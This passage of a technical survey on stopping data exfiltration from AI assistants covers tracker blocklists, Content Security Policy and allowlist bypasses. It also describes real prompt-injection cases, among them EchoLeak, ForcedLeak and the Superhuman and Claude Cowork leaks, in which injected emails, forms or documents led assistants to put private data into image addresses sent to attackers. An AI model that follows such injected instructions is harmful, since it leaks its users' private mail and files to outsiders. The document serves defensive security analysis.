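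The identifiers also reached companies that had not asked for them, because trackers on the destination page often record the page's full address, including any identifier added to it. When an agent opens an address that contains private data, the data can spread in the same way, from the host that receives it to the analytics and advertising companies whose trackers are on its page.

Firefox and Chrome respond to redirect tracking by deleting the data stored by sites that the user has passed through only in redirects and has not recently interacted with. This breaks the link between one visit and the next, but the tracker has already received the address. Brave skips known tracking redirects and goes straight to the destination, so the tracker receives nothing. Only Brave's approach would help against data theft, and only if Brave recognises the redirect.

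To remove identifiers from links, several browsers delete known tracking parameters before they send a request. A parameter is a named value in the query, such as `page=soup` in the address of the soup picture. When Munir and colleagues compared the lists in 2023, Firefox removed 23 parameters, Safari 24 and Brave 59. The extension uBlock Origin had 46 parameter rules, and the blocker AdGuard had more than a thousand. The table lists the browsers' built-in protections as Vekaria and colleagues describe them.

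| Browser | Blocking of known trackers | Trackers behind a CNAME alias | Removal of known parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brave | Own list and analysis of scripts | Checks the alias and the real name | Yes |
| Safari | Blocklist and learned classifier | Shortens cookie lifetime | In private browsing |
| Firefox | Disconnect's list | No defence | In strict mode |
| Edge | Disconnect's list | No defence | No |
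| Chrome | None | No defence | No |

### Which parameters does the page need?

Suppose a link contains `id=84213`. The number might identify a recipe, in which case the page won't load without it, or it might identify the reader. The address doesn't show which, because the server's owner decides what each parameter means.

CrumbCruncher tried to tell tracking parameters from harmless ones automatically by comparing users. Even after filtering out dates, web addresses and very short values, Randall and colleagues had to remove 577 of the remaining 1,581 candidates by hand. Many of those removed were ordinary words or labels, such as "share_button" or the language code "en-US", that happened to differ between visits.

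The comparison can also miss real identifiers. Munir and colleagues found that almost 80% of the long values sent to known trackers changed between one crawl and the next. The parameter in which Facebook's tracking pixel sends its own cookie changed in about 87% of cases. A test that treats every value that changes for the same user as harmless would miss these.

Removing the whole query would be simpler, but it would break many pages. Munir and colleagues cite a link to an art school's website that contains both the campus name, `school=newyork`, and Google's click identifier. In their crawl of 20,000 sites, 51,736 requests contained at least one parameter from the browsers' and extensions' removal lists, and only 248 of those contained no other parameters. On average, a listed parameter appeared with about sixteen others. Some of these were surely trackers that nobody had listed yet, but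 a browser can't easily identify them.

List authors therefore tend to include only parameters they are sure about. The lists caught about 10% of the tracking values in Munir's test data. They produced no false positives, but this result means less because the researchers had used most of the same lists to label the data.

Munir and colleagues' tool, PURL, traces where the values in a web address came from. It records how a page's scripts run, including which script reads a cookie and which request later contains the cookie's value. A classifier then classifies each part of the address as tracking or not, and it was right 98.7% of the time on the labelled data. PURL is too slow to run while someone browses, so they used it to produce a list of parts to remove, which AdGuard adopted.

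Websites can still make tracking parameters impractical to remove. Facebook merged several parameters into one encrypted string in the path of its links, so a browser that deletes the string can't load the post. PURL identified 83% of the merged values the researchers created to imitate this, but identifying the string doesn't separate the tracking identifier from the part the page needs.

Removing known parameters does very little to protect an agent. A tracker's parameter has a fixed name because software on many sites has to write and read it, but an attacker can use any name, or no parameters at all. PURL's idea of following the data is more promising, but it is also hard to apply to agents. A script usually copies a cookie's value exactly or scrambles it in a standard way, whereas a language model can summarise, translate or reword what it reads, so a program that compares the address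 with the user's mailbox might find no match.

### Why a new domain costs a tracker more than a thief

Trackers could in principle escape a blocklist by constantly changing their domains. Snyder and colleagues recorded 1,612 cases in which an advertiser's file moved to another domain after EasyList began blocking it, in one case to a name that looked almost identical. But they found no general tendency for blocked files to escape this way, and blocking rates did not fall back to their earlier level.

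The reason is mostly that changing addresses is difficult and expensive for trackers. Websites write a tracker's address into their pages, and when the tracker moves, those pages lose contact with it until somebody updates them. Frequent changes also prevent browsers from reusing stored files, so the tracker has to serve them again and pay for the traffic. Changing parameters is difficult too, as Munir and colleagues note, because the software that writes them and the software that reads them often belong to different organisations. An advertising company that wants to recognise people across thousands of sites has to be easy for those sites to find, so list authors can easily find it too.

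An attacker who wants to steal data from an agent has none of these difficulties. Each injection needs only one working address. A new domain typically costs around ten dollars a year, and no partner has to update anything when the attacker abandons it. The file at the address doesn't need to exist, since the theft is complete when the request arrives.

List maintainers also learn about such a host too late. They find trackers because many people see the same one on many sites, and a single rule then protects everybody. A host used against one company may appear in one conversation, possibly without the user noticing. Even if somebody reports it and EasyList's volunteers add a rule within the hour, the data has already leaked, and the rule protects nobody else if the attacker never uses the host again. Safari's classifier would presumably do no better, because a host that appears once provides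 almost no data for classifying it.

Another gap is that blockers normally let through the page that the user opens, so an agent that opens a malicious page directly may bypass the list even when the list contains its host. This exemption suits a person who chose to visit the page, but an agent may have taken the address from text that a stranger wrote. Anyone who adapts an ad blocker for agents should therefore remove the exemption.

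### Uses of blocklists for agents

Blocklists remain useful for blocking trackers. *Beyond the Landing Page* (2026) compared AI browsing agents with other automated crawlers and with human visitors. The agents encountered more third-party tracking than the other crawlers did, and a larger share of the trackers that people encountered. They also encountered some tracking that was absent from the human visits. When an agent browses while logged in to its user's accounts, trackers can add its visits to the user's profile. Standard lists should block much of this tracking, and some browser agents can use the tracker protection built into the browser they run in.

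A list can also block known logging services, which let anyone create a web address and read every request sent to it. Programmers use these services to test software, but they work equally well for collecting stolen data. Many people share the same few domains, which therefore stay stable enough to list. A general ad blocker would annoy programmers by blocking these services, but an agent that books travel or answers email has no reason to contact them. Blocking them interferes little with such an agent's work and stops attackers who don't bother to run their own server.

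Security companies also maintain lists of scam and malware sites, but AI products have been slow to use them. *Scam2Prompt* (2025) examined whether language models put scam addresses into the code they write. Reliable services for checking such addresses already existed, but the researchers knew of no production model whose answers were checked with one. When they told an agent built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to check the safety of every address with a web search, the rate at which it produced malicious addresses fell from 50% to 29%.

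An automatic lookup before each answer or fetch would be better, because it wouldn't depend on the model to run the check or interpret the results correctly. It would work best against scams, which need many victims and so get reported. Nothing in the study suggests that it would work as well against a domain newly registered for a single target.

Another option is to judge unfamiliar addresses by their appearance. *MalURLBench* (2026) attributes the models' failures mainly to a lack of knowledge about malicious addresses. Its remedy, URLGuard, is a small language model trained on 280 examples, half of them malicious. URLGuard examines each address before the agent may fetch it, and could catch addresses that imitate a well-known company even if it hasn't seen the exact domain before. However, an address used to send out stolen data can look completely ordinary, since it only has to reach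 the attacker's server and no person has to trust it.

Some tests make filters look more effective than they are. In *Silent Egress* (2026), a filter on suspicious domains, network addresses and paths blocked every leak, but the attacker's domain was clearly outside what the policy allowed. A real attacker can choose a less conspicuous domain.

It therefore makes sense to run a blocklist in an agent's browser or fetch tool, but not to rely on it to prevent data theft. For agents with a narrow job, *Building Browser Agents* (2025) recommends an allowlist, which permits a few named domains and refuses the rest. For example, an agent that copies customer records into a sales system could contact only the two services involved. Registering a new domain would not help an attacker, because the software refuses any host that is not on the list.

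## Content Security Policy as a limit on where data can go

Website owners can send browsers a Content Security Policy (CSP), a header that can list the hosts their pages may load resources from. GitHub uses it to block images from hosts it doesn't own. But CSP is mainly meant to stop attackers from running scripts on other people's pages, and browser engineers have argued for more than a decade about whether it should also stop data from leaving.

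### How a browser applies a policy

The server sends the policy with the page. W3C's *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2026), the August 2026 working draft of the standard, defines a policy as a series of directives, most of which have a name and a list of permitted sources. `img-src` covers images, `font-src` fonts and `script-src` scripts. `connect-src` covers connections that scripts on the page open to send or receive data. `default-src` covers every type of content that has no directive of its own.

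Suppose a chat product at `https://chat.example.com` sends this policy with its page:

```
Content-Security-Policy: default-src 'self';
    img-src 'self' https://images.example.net;
    connect-src 'self' https://api.example.com
```

The keyword `'self'` stands for the page's own site. A directive for one type of content replaces `default-src` for that type instead of adding to it, so the policy has to repeat `'self'` for images and connections. The table shows what the browser does with four requests from this page.

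| Request | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Image at `https://images.example.net/pot.png?page=soup` | Allowed | `img-src` lists the host |
| Image at `https://photos.example.org/pot.png` | Blocked | `img-src` does not list the host |
| Text that a script sends to `https://images.example.net/notes` | Blocked | `connect-src` does not list the host, although `img-src` does |
| Image at `https://images.example.net/old.png`, which redirects to `https://photos.example.org/pot.png` | First request allowed, second blocked | The browser checks the new address after every redirect |

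To decide whether to load the first image, the browser compares the scheme (`https`), the host and the port with the entries in the policy. An entry can also include a path, which limits it to one folder or file. But the browser never compares the query, so it would also allow the request if `soup` were a sentence from the user's email. Because CSP limits only who receives data, its protection depends entirely on the permitted hosts.

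A wildcard can permit more hosts than the developer intended. The entry `*.example.com` permits every subdomain of `example.com`. If a hosting company gives each customer a subdomain, a wildcard for the company's domain permits every customer's subdomain, including that of an attacker who opens an account.

Paths in a policy also restrict less than they appear to, because after a redirect the browser still checks the host but ignores the path. W3C made this exception to protect the visitor's privacy. Without it, a malicious page could try different paths in its policy and use the blocked requests to work out where another site had redirected the visitor. That might show whether the visitor was logged in there.

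A website can ask the browser to report requests that its policy blocks, and can test a new policy in a mode that reports violations without blocking them. Under the draft, a report includes the address that the page originally requested, with its query, so a report about a blocked leak contains the private data itself. A chat provider could use these reports to notice prompt injections early, but it would do better to collect them on its own server than to have browsers send them to an outside monitoring company.

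### The dispute over exfiltration

Engineers at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, promised from the start that Content Security Policy (CSP) would protect against leaks. In *Reining in the Web with Content Security Policy*, Stamm, Sterne and Markham (2010) described "data leak attacks", which might expose anything from visitors' network addresses to their bank account numbers. With CSP, information that visitors gave to a site would go only to that site and to hosts it had authorised, even if an attacker added code to the page. They made an exception for links that the user clicks, because they considered tricking people into clicking to be outside CSP's scope.

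Every policy in the 2010 design had to include a catch-all directive for requests that no other directive covered. The current equivalent, `default-src`, is optional, so a valid policy can leave some types of request unrestricted.

Other engineers never accepted the promise that CSP would stop exfiltration. Mozilla's *Security/CSP/Design Considerations* gives CSP's main goal as preventing malicious code from getting into a website and running there. On a W3C mailing list, Zalewski (2014) doubted that CSP prevented exfiltration, since a script already running on a page could pass data to another window. West (2014), an editor of the specification, shared this pessimism about the web but still wanted to close leaks where possible and make attacks "non-trivial", even if CSP probably couldn't make them impossible. Later that year, Daniel Veditz of Mozilla wrote that stopping exfiltration had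 not been a goal of CSP, and Brian Smith (2014) replied that it was a goal of the people who used CSP.

Some researchers had meanwhile built security tools on the more optimistic view. *Data Exfiltration in the Face of CSP* (Van Acker, Hausknecht and Sabelfeld, 2016) names two that relied on CSP to stop code from communicating with the outside. COWL confines untrusted code that has read sensitive data, and SandPass, which Van Acker had helped develop, isolates third-party code such as password-strength meters. The paper asked for the standard to state clearly whether preventing exfiltration was a goal.

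The 2026 draft comes close to West's position. Its list of goals doesn't mention exfiltration, but a later, non-binding section explains that developers can mitigate it by using CSP to allowlist servers. W3C warns that a policy without `default-src` cannot mitigate exfiltration, because some types of request have no directive of their own. It also warns that the protection depends on the "least-restrictive directive allowlist". For example, the policy `default-src 'none'; img-src *` allows images from any server, so data can go to any server too.

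The argument resumed in 2024, when yoavweiss (2024), in *CSP and data exfiltration*, asked on GitHub whether the working group should make preventing exfiltration an explicit goal. Veditz recalled that it had once been "an explicit NON-goal". Artur Janc, a security engineer at Google, argued that preventing exfiltration is all-or-nothing, and that it would require three things:

1. CSP would have to cover every kind of network request.
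2. Browsers would have to restrict the ways in which pages open in the same browser exchange messages or share stored data.
3. Browsers would have to close covert channels, in which one page signals to another through, say, how heavily it uses the processor.

Janc could imagine browser makers doing the first two with considerable effort, but knew of no realistic solution for the third. Developers also often misconfigure CSP, and more directives would give them more to get wrong. Janc preferred a separate feature that would cut a document off from all these channels at once.

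A developer of Claude's artifacts, which are small programs that the model writes and the user's browser runs, disagreed and explained that the feature relied heavily on CSP. The developer argued that closing the first two groups of channels would make attacks much harder, and that security often means making an attack unlikely enough. Another participant, weizman, pointed out that websites now consist largely of third-party code, which their owners can't always move into an isolated frame.

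Janc's argument is convincing when an attacker can run scripts on the page and has another page open in the same browser. But it assumes that an attacker who can add content to a page without running scripts will generally be unable to steal its secrets, because nothing on the page would put them into an outgoing address. This assumption fails for chat products, because the language model has already read the secrets and can write them into the address of an ordinary markdown image.

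This makes `img-src` much more valuable in a chat window than on most other websites. For chat windows, a correspondent was right to object, in an earlier exchange with Janc, that attackers have long used images to carry data out. Janc had apparently seen almost no security benefit in setting `img-src`. A markdown image runs no code, so it also can't use covert channels. If a chat product displays only formatted text and images, a strict policy can therefore come close to the complete protection that Janc considered out of reach for pages running an attacker's scripts.

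### Leaks through prefetching

Browsers do some work early to make pages load faster. In DNS prefetching, the browser looks up a host's network address before the user clicks a link to it. In resource prefetching, it downloads a file the user may need soon. A lookup alone can take 200 milliseconds to a few seconds, according to measurements that Van Acker and colleagues cite.

Both kinds of prefetching can leak data. Resource prefetching sends the file's full address to its server, as any download does. DNS prefetching looks up only the host name, but the query normally reaches the name server run by the domain's owner, who can read any data in the name.

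Van Acker and colleagues tested twelve popular desktop and mobile browsers under a policy that allowed scripts from the page's own site and nothing else. They generated a test page for every combination of conditions, such as whether the page used HTTPS and which kind of prefetching it requested. Each page tried to send out a unique identifier, and the researchers watched for it at their own name server and web server.

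All twelve browsers leaked data, though one did so only under certain conditions. Three of them, Internet Explorer 11, its phone version and UCBrowser, didn't support CSP, so their leaks aren't evidence of gaps in the standard. The other nine included Chrome, Firefox, Edge, Opera and Safari. The leaks were less serious in Safari on computers and phones, which leaked only through DNS lookups, while the other browsers also sent complete web requests. Automatic DNS prefetching, which looks up the hosts in a page's links, was on by default only for pages without HTTPS.

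The researchers also visited 879,407 pages on the 10,000 most popular domains. Of these pages, 31,364 had a policy, and only 1,322 of those (about 4%) had one that would have stopped an ordinary request to an attacker's host. Prefetching was a minor problem for most sites at the time, because their policies let data out by simpler routes. It mattered more to the few sites whose developers had written a strict policy and trusted it. Automatic DNS prefetching was on for 894 of the 1,322 pages, because they didn't use HTTPS and their developers had not turned it off.

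The standard now covers resource prefetching. If a policy contains `default-src`, the 2026 draft requires the prefetched address to match a source that at least one directive permits, so a host that the developer listed only for images can also receive prefetch requests. Without `default-src`, the browser allows all prefetch requests. The Claude developer still mentioned prefetching as a danger in September 2024, but two months later another participant in the GitHub discussion had not seen anyone use it to get past a policy with `default-src 'none'`.

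The draft still has no directive for DNS prefetching, although Van Acker and colleagues proposed one. Van Kesteren (2016), who edits several web standards, wrote that CSP should cover DNS prefetching and couldn't see why it didn't. Janc answered that engineers were "nowhere near solving" exfiltration in general, but were close to preventing malicious scripts from running.

The draft has a directive that can turn off WebRTC, a technology for direct connections such as video calls. But when the same GitHub participant added it to a policy in November 2024, the browser reported an error, so developers should check that a browser supports the directive before relying on it.

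The largest gap in CSP is navigation to another page. CSP can limit where forms send their contents and which pages load in frames, but no directive covers an ordinary link or a script that sends the tab to a new address. The working group considered a directive called `navigate-to`, but according to Janc, it had its own problems with leaks through redirects. CentralCSP's *Connection-Allowlist* describes a newer header, which Google is testing in Chrome, that is meant to block every connection the page's list doesn't permit.

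### Policies that permit too much

Most real policies in 2016 were far weaker than the one in the browser tests. In *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!*, Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues (2016) used Google's search index to collect 26,011 distinct policies from 1,680,867 hosts. They tested whether each policy protected against cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a script to run on someone else's page. Of the policies meant to limit scripts, 94.68% were ineffective, and 99.34% of the hosts with CSP had a policy that gave no protection against this attack.

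Developers had effectively turned the protection off in about 91% of the distinct policies, by allowing scripts written directly into the page or scripts from any host. At least half of the stricter policies also failed, either through subtler mistakes or because a permitted host also served something that an attacker could use to run code. Of the 15 hosts that policies most often permitted for scripts, 14 served something an attacker could use this way.

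These figures concern script injection and don't measure how many policies would stop a leak through an image. A policy that is useless against scripts could still limit images well. But developers can make the same mistake with data when they permit a host for one purpose and overlook what else it does. Van Acker and colleagues give the example of analytics services, which many sites permit. An attacker can send stolen data to such a service and read it in their own account. In *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, Willison (2026) reports a similar weakness in the email app Superhuman, whose policy permitted images from a Google domain that also hosts forms.

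Weichselbaum and colleagues concluded that nobody can keep a list of script hosts secure for a complex application. They recommended nonces instead. A nonce is a random value that the server generates for each page and attaches to its own scripts, and the browser refuses to run scripts without it. W3C now uses the name "Strict CSP" for policies based on nonces or on cryptographic hashes of the permitted scripts, and describes them as an effective defence against cross-site scripting.

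A Strict CSP does little against exfiltration. W3C's examples restrict scripts and the base URL for relative links, but they contain neither `default-src` nor `img-src`. If a chat product copied one of them, it would be well protected against injected scripts, but the browser would still load a markdown image from any host. To prevent this, its developers would need to add a restrictive `default-src` and an `img-src` that lists only a few hosts.

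More recent figures suggest that many policies still protect less than they seem to. In CentralCSP's *State of the Web 2026* (2026), which covers 521,442 domains, sites averaged 95.8 out of 100 for how cleanly they had written their security headers, but only 28.2 for how much protection those headers gave. CentralCSP devised these scores, which also cover headers other than CSP, so they aren't comparable with the 2016 percentages.

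### Which of an agent's requests a policy covers

A browser applies a Content Security Policy only to the page it arrives with. An agent can cause requests from several places other than the chat page, and the chat page's policy doesn't affect most of those requests.

| Cause of the request | Where the request starts | Does the chat page's policy apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Markdown image in an answer | User's browser | Yes |
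| Link in an answer that the user clicks | User's browser | No |
| Program that the model wrote, running in a frame | User's browser | Only if the frame inherits the policy; otherwise the frame needs its own |
| Page that a fetch tool opens | Usually the provider's server | No |
| Code in a sandbox on the provider's server | Sandbox | No |
| Image in an email that the agent sends | Mail program or its image proxy | No |
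| Page that a browser agent opens | Browser | No; only the opened page's own policy |

CSP works well for markdown images because a chat product needs images from few sources, mostly its own icons, files its users upload and pictures its models generate. W3C suggests starting with `default-src 'none'` and adding only what the page needs, which is practical for a chat window because one company writes the whole page. The provider still has to ensure that outsiders can't read what the permitted hosts receive.

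A product that shows pictures from across the web is harder to protect because its developers can't list every host in advance, and permitting all of them would remove the protection. They can instead permit only their own image proxy, but CSP doesn't control which outside addresses the proxy then requests. GitHub had this arrangement in Copilot Chat when a researcher found a way to leak private code through its proxy.

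Apps that display answers without a web page need separate protection. A company might fix a leak on its website by changing the header, while its phone app continues to load the same images. The app's developers would then have to add a check on image addresses to the app's own code.

Programs that a model writes are harder to contain than images, because they run code and can use the channels that Janc listed. The Claude developer explained that such a program can contain private information from the conversation in its text, so isolating it from the user's account isn't enough. CSP reduces the risk of leaks from these programs but can't guarantee that nothing leaks. Keeping the most sensitive data out of the programs would help, as would turning off features they rarely need, such as WebRTC, which the developer said would be completely acceptable to lose.

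The provider has to limit a fetch tool's destinations in the tool itself or in the network, and CSP's treatment of redirects is worth copying there. If the tool checks only the first address, a permitted site can redirect it to a host that isn't on the list. Checking each new address before following it would prevent this.

Browser agents can't rely on Content Security Policy to limit where data goes, because each website sets the policy for its own pages. An attacker's page can have a policy that permits everything, or no policy at all. A bank's strict policy limits what the bank's page can load, but it doesn't stop an agent that has read the page from opening another site in a new tab. Agents that run as browser extensions are even less constrained. W3C advises browser makers not to let a page's policy interfere with extensions, because users' wishes should generally take priority over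 those of the page's author, and Chrome exempts extensions from some of its checks. This makes sense for an ad blocker that the user chose to install, but an agent may be following a stranger's instructions, so the extension itself or the browser has to limit where the agent can send data.

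## Lists of permitted hosts in shipped AI assistants

In 2023, Microsoft began restricting Bing Chat, its search engine's chatbot, to images from a list of permitted hosts. Other companies have used similar lists in their assistants, and researchers have repeatedly found ways past them. In the best-documented cases, the software enforced the list correctly, and the weak point was a host on it. Some of these hosts forwarded data to outsiders or stored it where outsiders could read it. In one case, the permitted domain had expired, so anyone could buy it.

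### Bing Chat's four hosts

Johann Rehberger reported an image leak in Bing Chat to Microsoft on 8 April 2023. *Bing Chat*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, explains that a comment or an advertisement on a web page was enough to take over a conversation about that page. In the demonstration, the injected text took control of the chatbot right away. Two turns later, the chatbot put a secret from the page into an image's address, and the browser loaded the image.

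On 15 June Microsoft told Rehberger that it had fixed the problem, and the earlier attack no longer worked. Bing Chat now had a Content Security Policy that permitted images from four hosts, all of them under `bing.com`. Bing Chat could draw pictures on request, so blocking all images would have broken that feature. Rehberger couldn't tell whether Microsoft had changed anything else.

Bing Chat also seemed to have blocked Rehberger's test domain. That block would not have stopped an attacker who used a different domain, whereas the policy blocked every host except the four it permitted.

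*Piloting Edge Copilot*, a conference talk by Kokatsu, describes a stricter design for the assistant in Microsoft's Edge browser. According to the talk, the service behind the assistant uses nonces to control scripts and has separate lists for images, frames and connections. The lists also differ between parts of the service, so a page that needs few hosts doesn't have to permit all those another page needs.

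### Hosts that forward requests

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, can read its user's email and files. In January 2025 the security firm Aim Security found that an outsider could steal this material by sending the user an email. The attack, called EchoLeak, worked without a click when the user asked Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email.

Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstructed the attack from public accounts without reproducing it. Copilot had three defences:

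- A classifier looked for prompt injections in incoming text, but the email read like an ordinary request to a colleague.
- A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed a less common way of writing them.
- A Content Security Policy blocked images from unknown hosts, but it permitted a Microsoft Teams service that fetches other addresses to make previews.

The browser therefore requested the image from Microsoft, as the policy allowed, and Microsoft's server requested the attacker's address, which contained the private data.

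Microsoft made some repairs in April 2025 and completed the fix on its own servers in May. It disclosed the flaw on 11 June, and customers didn't have to do anything. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips some links and embedded images from outside content before the model reads it. Administrators can reportedly also keep Copilot from using outside messages in certain contexts. Reddy and Gujral don't say whether Microsoft changed the Teams service or removed it from the list.

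Reddy and Gujral seem to go too far in calling EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing actual data theft from an AI product in use. Microsoft had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw, and Rehberger had already demonstrated a leak from Bing Chat two years earlier. Unlike the Bing Chat leak, EchoLeak gave anyone who could email an employee access to the company's internal files.

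In the public vulnerability database GCVE (2025), Microsoft scored EchoLeak's severity at 9.3 out of 10, and the US government's National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5. In the same record, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed no exploitation three days after the flaw became public.

A year later, the security firm Varonis found a similar gap in Copilot's search page for businesses. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack in which the victim had to click a link to a genuine Microsoft site. The link started a search that contained the attacker's instructions. The Next Web points out that phishing filters were unlikely to flag the link because its address belonged to Microsoft.

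Copilot's safeguard turned any markup in an answer into harmless text, but only after the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so by then it had already requested the image. The page's Content Security Policy permitted every host under `bing.com`, and Bing's search-by-image feature fetched pictures from whatever address it received. Bing's servers therefore forwarded the data to the attacker.

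Microsoft published its advisory, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, on 4 June 2026. It rates SearchLeak as critical, with a score of 6.5, and lists it as fully mitigated and not exploited, but doesn't describe the fix.

Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3 and SearchLeak 6.5, but most of that gap comes from a disagreement about how to score EchoLeak. Microsoft counted EchoLeak's effects as reaching beyond the vulnerable component and including some tampering with data, and the National Vulnerability Database did not. The database's assessment of EchoLeak matches Microsoft's assessment of SearchLeak except that SearchLeak requires a click, which accounts for one point of the gap.

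Reddy and Gujral advise developers to avoid wildcards, such as the one that permitted all of `bing.com`. This sensible advice might not have prevented SearchLeak, because the search-by-image feature was on `www.bing.com`, one of the four hosts that Microsoft had named individually for Bing Chat in 2023. Varonis recommends treating any permitted domain as a possible leak if it fetches addresses that users supply. It also advises developers to clean an answer as the browser displays it, which would have stopped SearchLeak before the browser contacted Bing.

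### A permitted domain that had expired

Agentforce is Salesforce's system for building AI agents that work with a company's customer records. Many companies have a website form where potential customers can leave their details, and Salesforce stores each submission as a sales lead. The security firm Noma found that an outsider could put a prompt injection into such a form. When an employee later asked Agentforce to process the lead, the agent put data from the customer records into the address of an image. Noma called the attack ForcedLeak.

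Salesforce had a Content Security Policy that should have blocked the image. But one of the domains on the policy's list of permitted domains had expired, and Noma's researchers bought it for $5. Salesforce Ben, a news site about Salesforce products, quotes Noma's description of the domain as "a trusted exfiltration channel". The list may have been safe at first, but it became unsafe when the domain's registration ran out, without any change to the list or to Salesforce's software.

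According to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*, a notice from Thailand's national computer emergency team, Salesforce learned of the flaw on 28 July 2025 and acknowledged it three days later. It introduced a new control on 8 September, and the flaw became public on 25 September. SecurityWeek reports that Salesforce also regained control of the expired domain.

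The Hacker News (2025) reports that the new control, Trusted URLs Enforcement, prevents Agentforce and Salesforce's other AI agents from sending output to untrusted addresses. It covers links as well as images, so it blocks more routes than recovering one domain did.

Customers now have to maintain part of the list. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* reports that administrators must add every outside domain their agents need, or the agents may stop working properly. An administrator who adds a supplier's domain today is unlikely to notice if the supplier goes out of business in three years, so the same fault could return on a customer's list. Salesforce could reduce this risk by automatically checking the registrations of all listed domains.

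Salesforce's *Security Advisories* lists no notice about ForcedLeak from July to early October 2025. In August, Salesforce announced other protections against prompt injection, under which agents would need a person's confirmation for actions such as resetting a password, cancelling an order or updating a customer's contact details. These confirmations prevent unwanted changes, but they would not have stopped ForcedLeak, because the browser loads images without confirmation.

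### Hosts that store what they receive

A permitted host can also leak data without forwarding it. An attacker who has an account with the service that runs the host can have the data stored there and collect it later.

The email app Superhuman had this problem in December 2025. Its Content Security Policy permitted images from `docs.google.com`, presumably to show pictures from Google Docs. That host also serves Google Forms, where anyone can create a form and read the answers. A form can accept an answer in its URL, so requesting an "image" from that URL submits the answer.

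In PromptArmor's demonstration, the user asked Superhuman's assistant to summarise recent mail. One of the messages, which the user didn't need to have opened, contained a prompt injection. The assistant put the contents of other emails into the address of an image, and the browser sent them to the attacker's form. PromptArmor obtained the full text of several emails in one answer, and parts of more than 40 in another test.

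Superhuman responded quickly after PromptArmor reported the flaw on the night of Friday, 5 December. It disabled the vulnerable features on Monday, deployed its first patch the next day, and extended the repairs to other parts of its products on 18 December. PromptArmor reported further problems on 5 January 2026, and Superhuman patched them before both companies published on 12 January. Willison (2026) credited Superhuman with treating the leak as an urgent incident.

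Removing Google's host from the policy would not have prevented all leaks, because Superhuman's email assistant could also search the web and would open any address, including one that contained text from the user's mailbox. Superhuman Go, a separate agent that reads web pages and connects to services such as Gmail, loaded images directly from an attacker's domain, so a prompt injection in an online review could leak financial figures from the user's email without a Google form.

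Other developers had the same problem with Google Forms. In April 2026, three months after the Superhuman report, PromptArmor told OpenAI that its agent Codex could leak a user's emails to a form through an image. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw. A developer who permits another company's host has to consider everything that company runs there, including services unrelated to images.

Claude Cowork is an agent for office work from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It uses a virtual machine, an isolated computer simulated in software, to run the code that Claude writes. A network filter limits which hosts that code can contact. Cowork's list of permitted hosts was part of this egress control, a limit on outgoing connections that software outside the model enforces. No browser or Content Security Policy is involved.

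Willison (2026) explains that the default list included Anthropic's own API, the service through which programs use Claude. The API can store files, and anyone can open an account. PromptArmor published *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* in January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Cowork. In the attack it describes, a malicious document made Claude upload the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account, using the attacker's account key. The filter allowed the connection because it went to Anthropic.

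In its report, PromptArmor blames a known weakness in Claude's code environment that Anthropic had not fixed before building Cowork on it. Apostol (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*, reported on 16 January that Anthropic had acknowledged the risk and was already updating the virtual machine.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) describes the later fix. A proxy inside the virtual machine now accepts only the access token that Anthropic issued for that machine, so code can't use the API with someone else's key. The proxy also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch outside resources, which should prevent the API from forwarding data.

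This repair keeps a useful host on the list while preventing outsiders from receiving data through it. It works because requests to the API must identify an account. It would not work for a Google form, which accepts answers from people who aren't logged in and sends those answers to the form's creator.

Anthropic later changed which of Cowork's tools the list covers. In March 2026 it warned customers that their network limits did not apply to web search. On 29 May, according to PromptArmor, Anthropic began letting administrators use their list to control which hosts Cowork fetches when it processes search results. According to Anthropic, web fetches currently run directly on the user's computer and follow the organisation's network settings, while the virtual machine has its own filter. Administrators therefore have to know about both the network settings and the virtual machine's filter.

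PromptArmor's reports on Superhuman and Cowork describe its own demonstrations, so they aren't evidence that anyone stole data this way. But such thefts would be hard to notice. Browsers send Content Security Policy violation reports only for requests that the policy blocks, so a leak through a permitted host doesn't trigger one. An upload to Anthropic's API would also look normal in the network log of a product that constantly uses that API.

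### Older versions of these faults on the web

Open redirects, a long-standing problem for web developers, are pages that send visitors to any address named in the link. Scammers use them because the link begins with the name of a site that people trust. A Content Security Policy handles open redirects reasonably well because its list of permitted hosts also applies to the redirect's destination.

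The Teams service and Bing's image search fetched the attacker's address from Microsoft's servers and returned the result, so the browser made only one request, to a permitted host. This is server-side request forgery, a kind of flaw that lets an outsider choose what requests a server makes. Varonis points out that this kind of flaw has been familiar for more than a decade.

Developers mostly worry that an outsider will use a preview service to reach machines inside the company's network, so they usually block its requests to private network addresses. Reddy and Gujral include this in their advice on proxies. Blocking those addresses doesn't stop an attacker from collecting stolen data on an ordinary public server, because a preview service has to be able to reach public servers. The engineers who built the Teams preview service may have had no reason to see its behaviour as a flaw. The behaviour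 became a flaw when another team's assistant, which had access to private email, could load images from the same host.

Storage on permitted sites is also an old problem, which Van Acker and colleagues showed in 2016 with the example of analytics services. An attacker who targets an AI assistant doesn't need to run a script on the page first, so developers who add an assistant need to examine their lists of permitted hosts more carefully than before.

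The same problem had appeared in AI assistants by 2023. Rehberger's *Hacking Google Bard*, on the blog Embrace The Red, describes an attempt to leak a conversation from Bard, then Google's chatbot, through an image. Google's Content Security Policy blocked the attempt, but Rehberger then found a way past the policy.

### What the lists prevented

Lists of permitted hosts still made attacks harder. The lists for Bard and Microsoft 365 Copilot blocked the simplest attack, an image on the attacker's own server, so researchers had to find a suitable permitted host and work out how to use it. Leaking data through images in Superhuman's email app required a Google form, while in Superhuman Go any domain worked.

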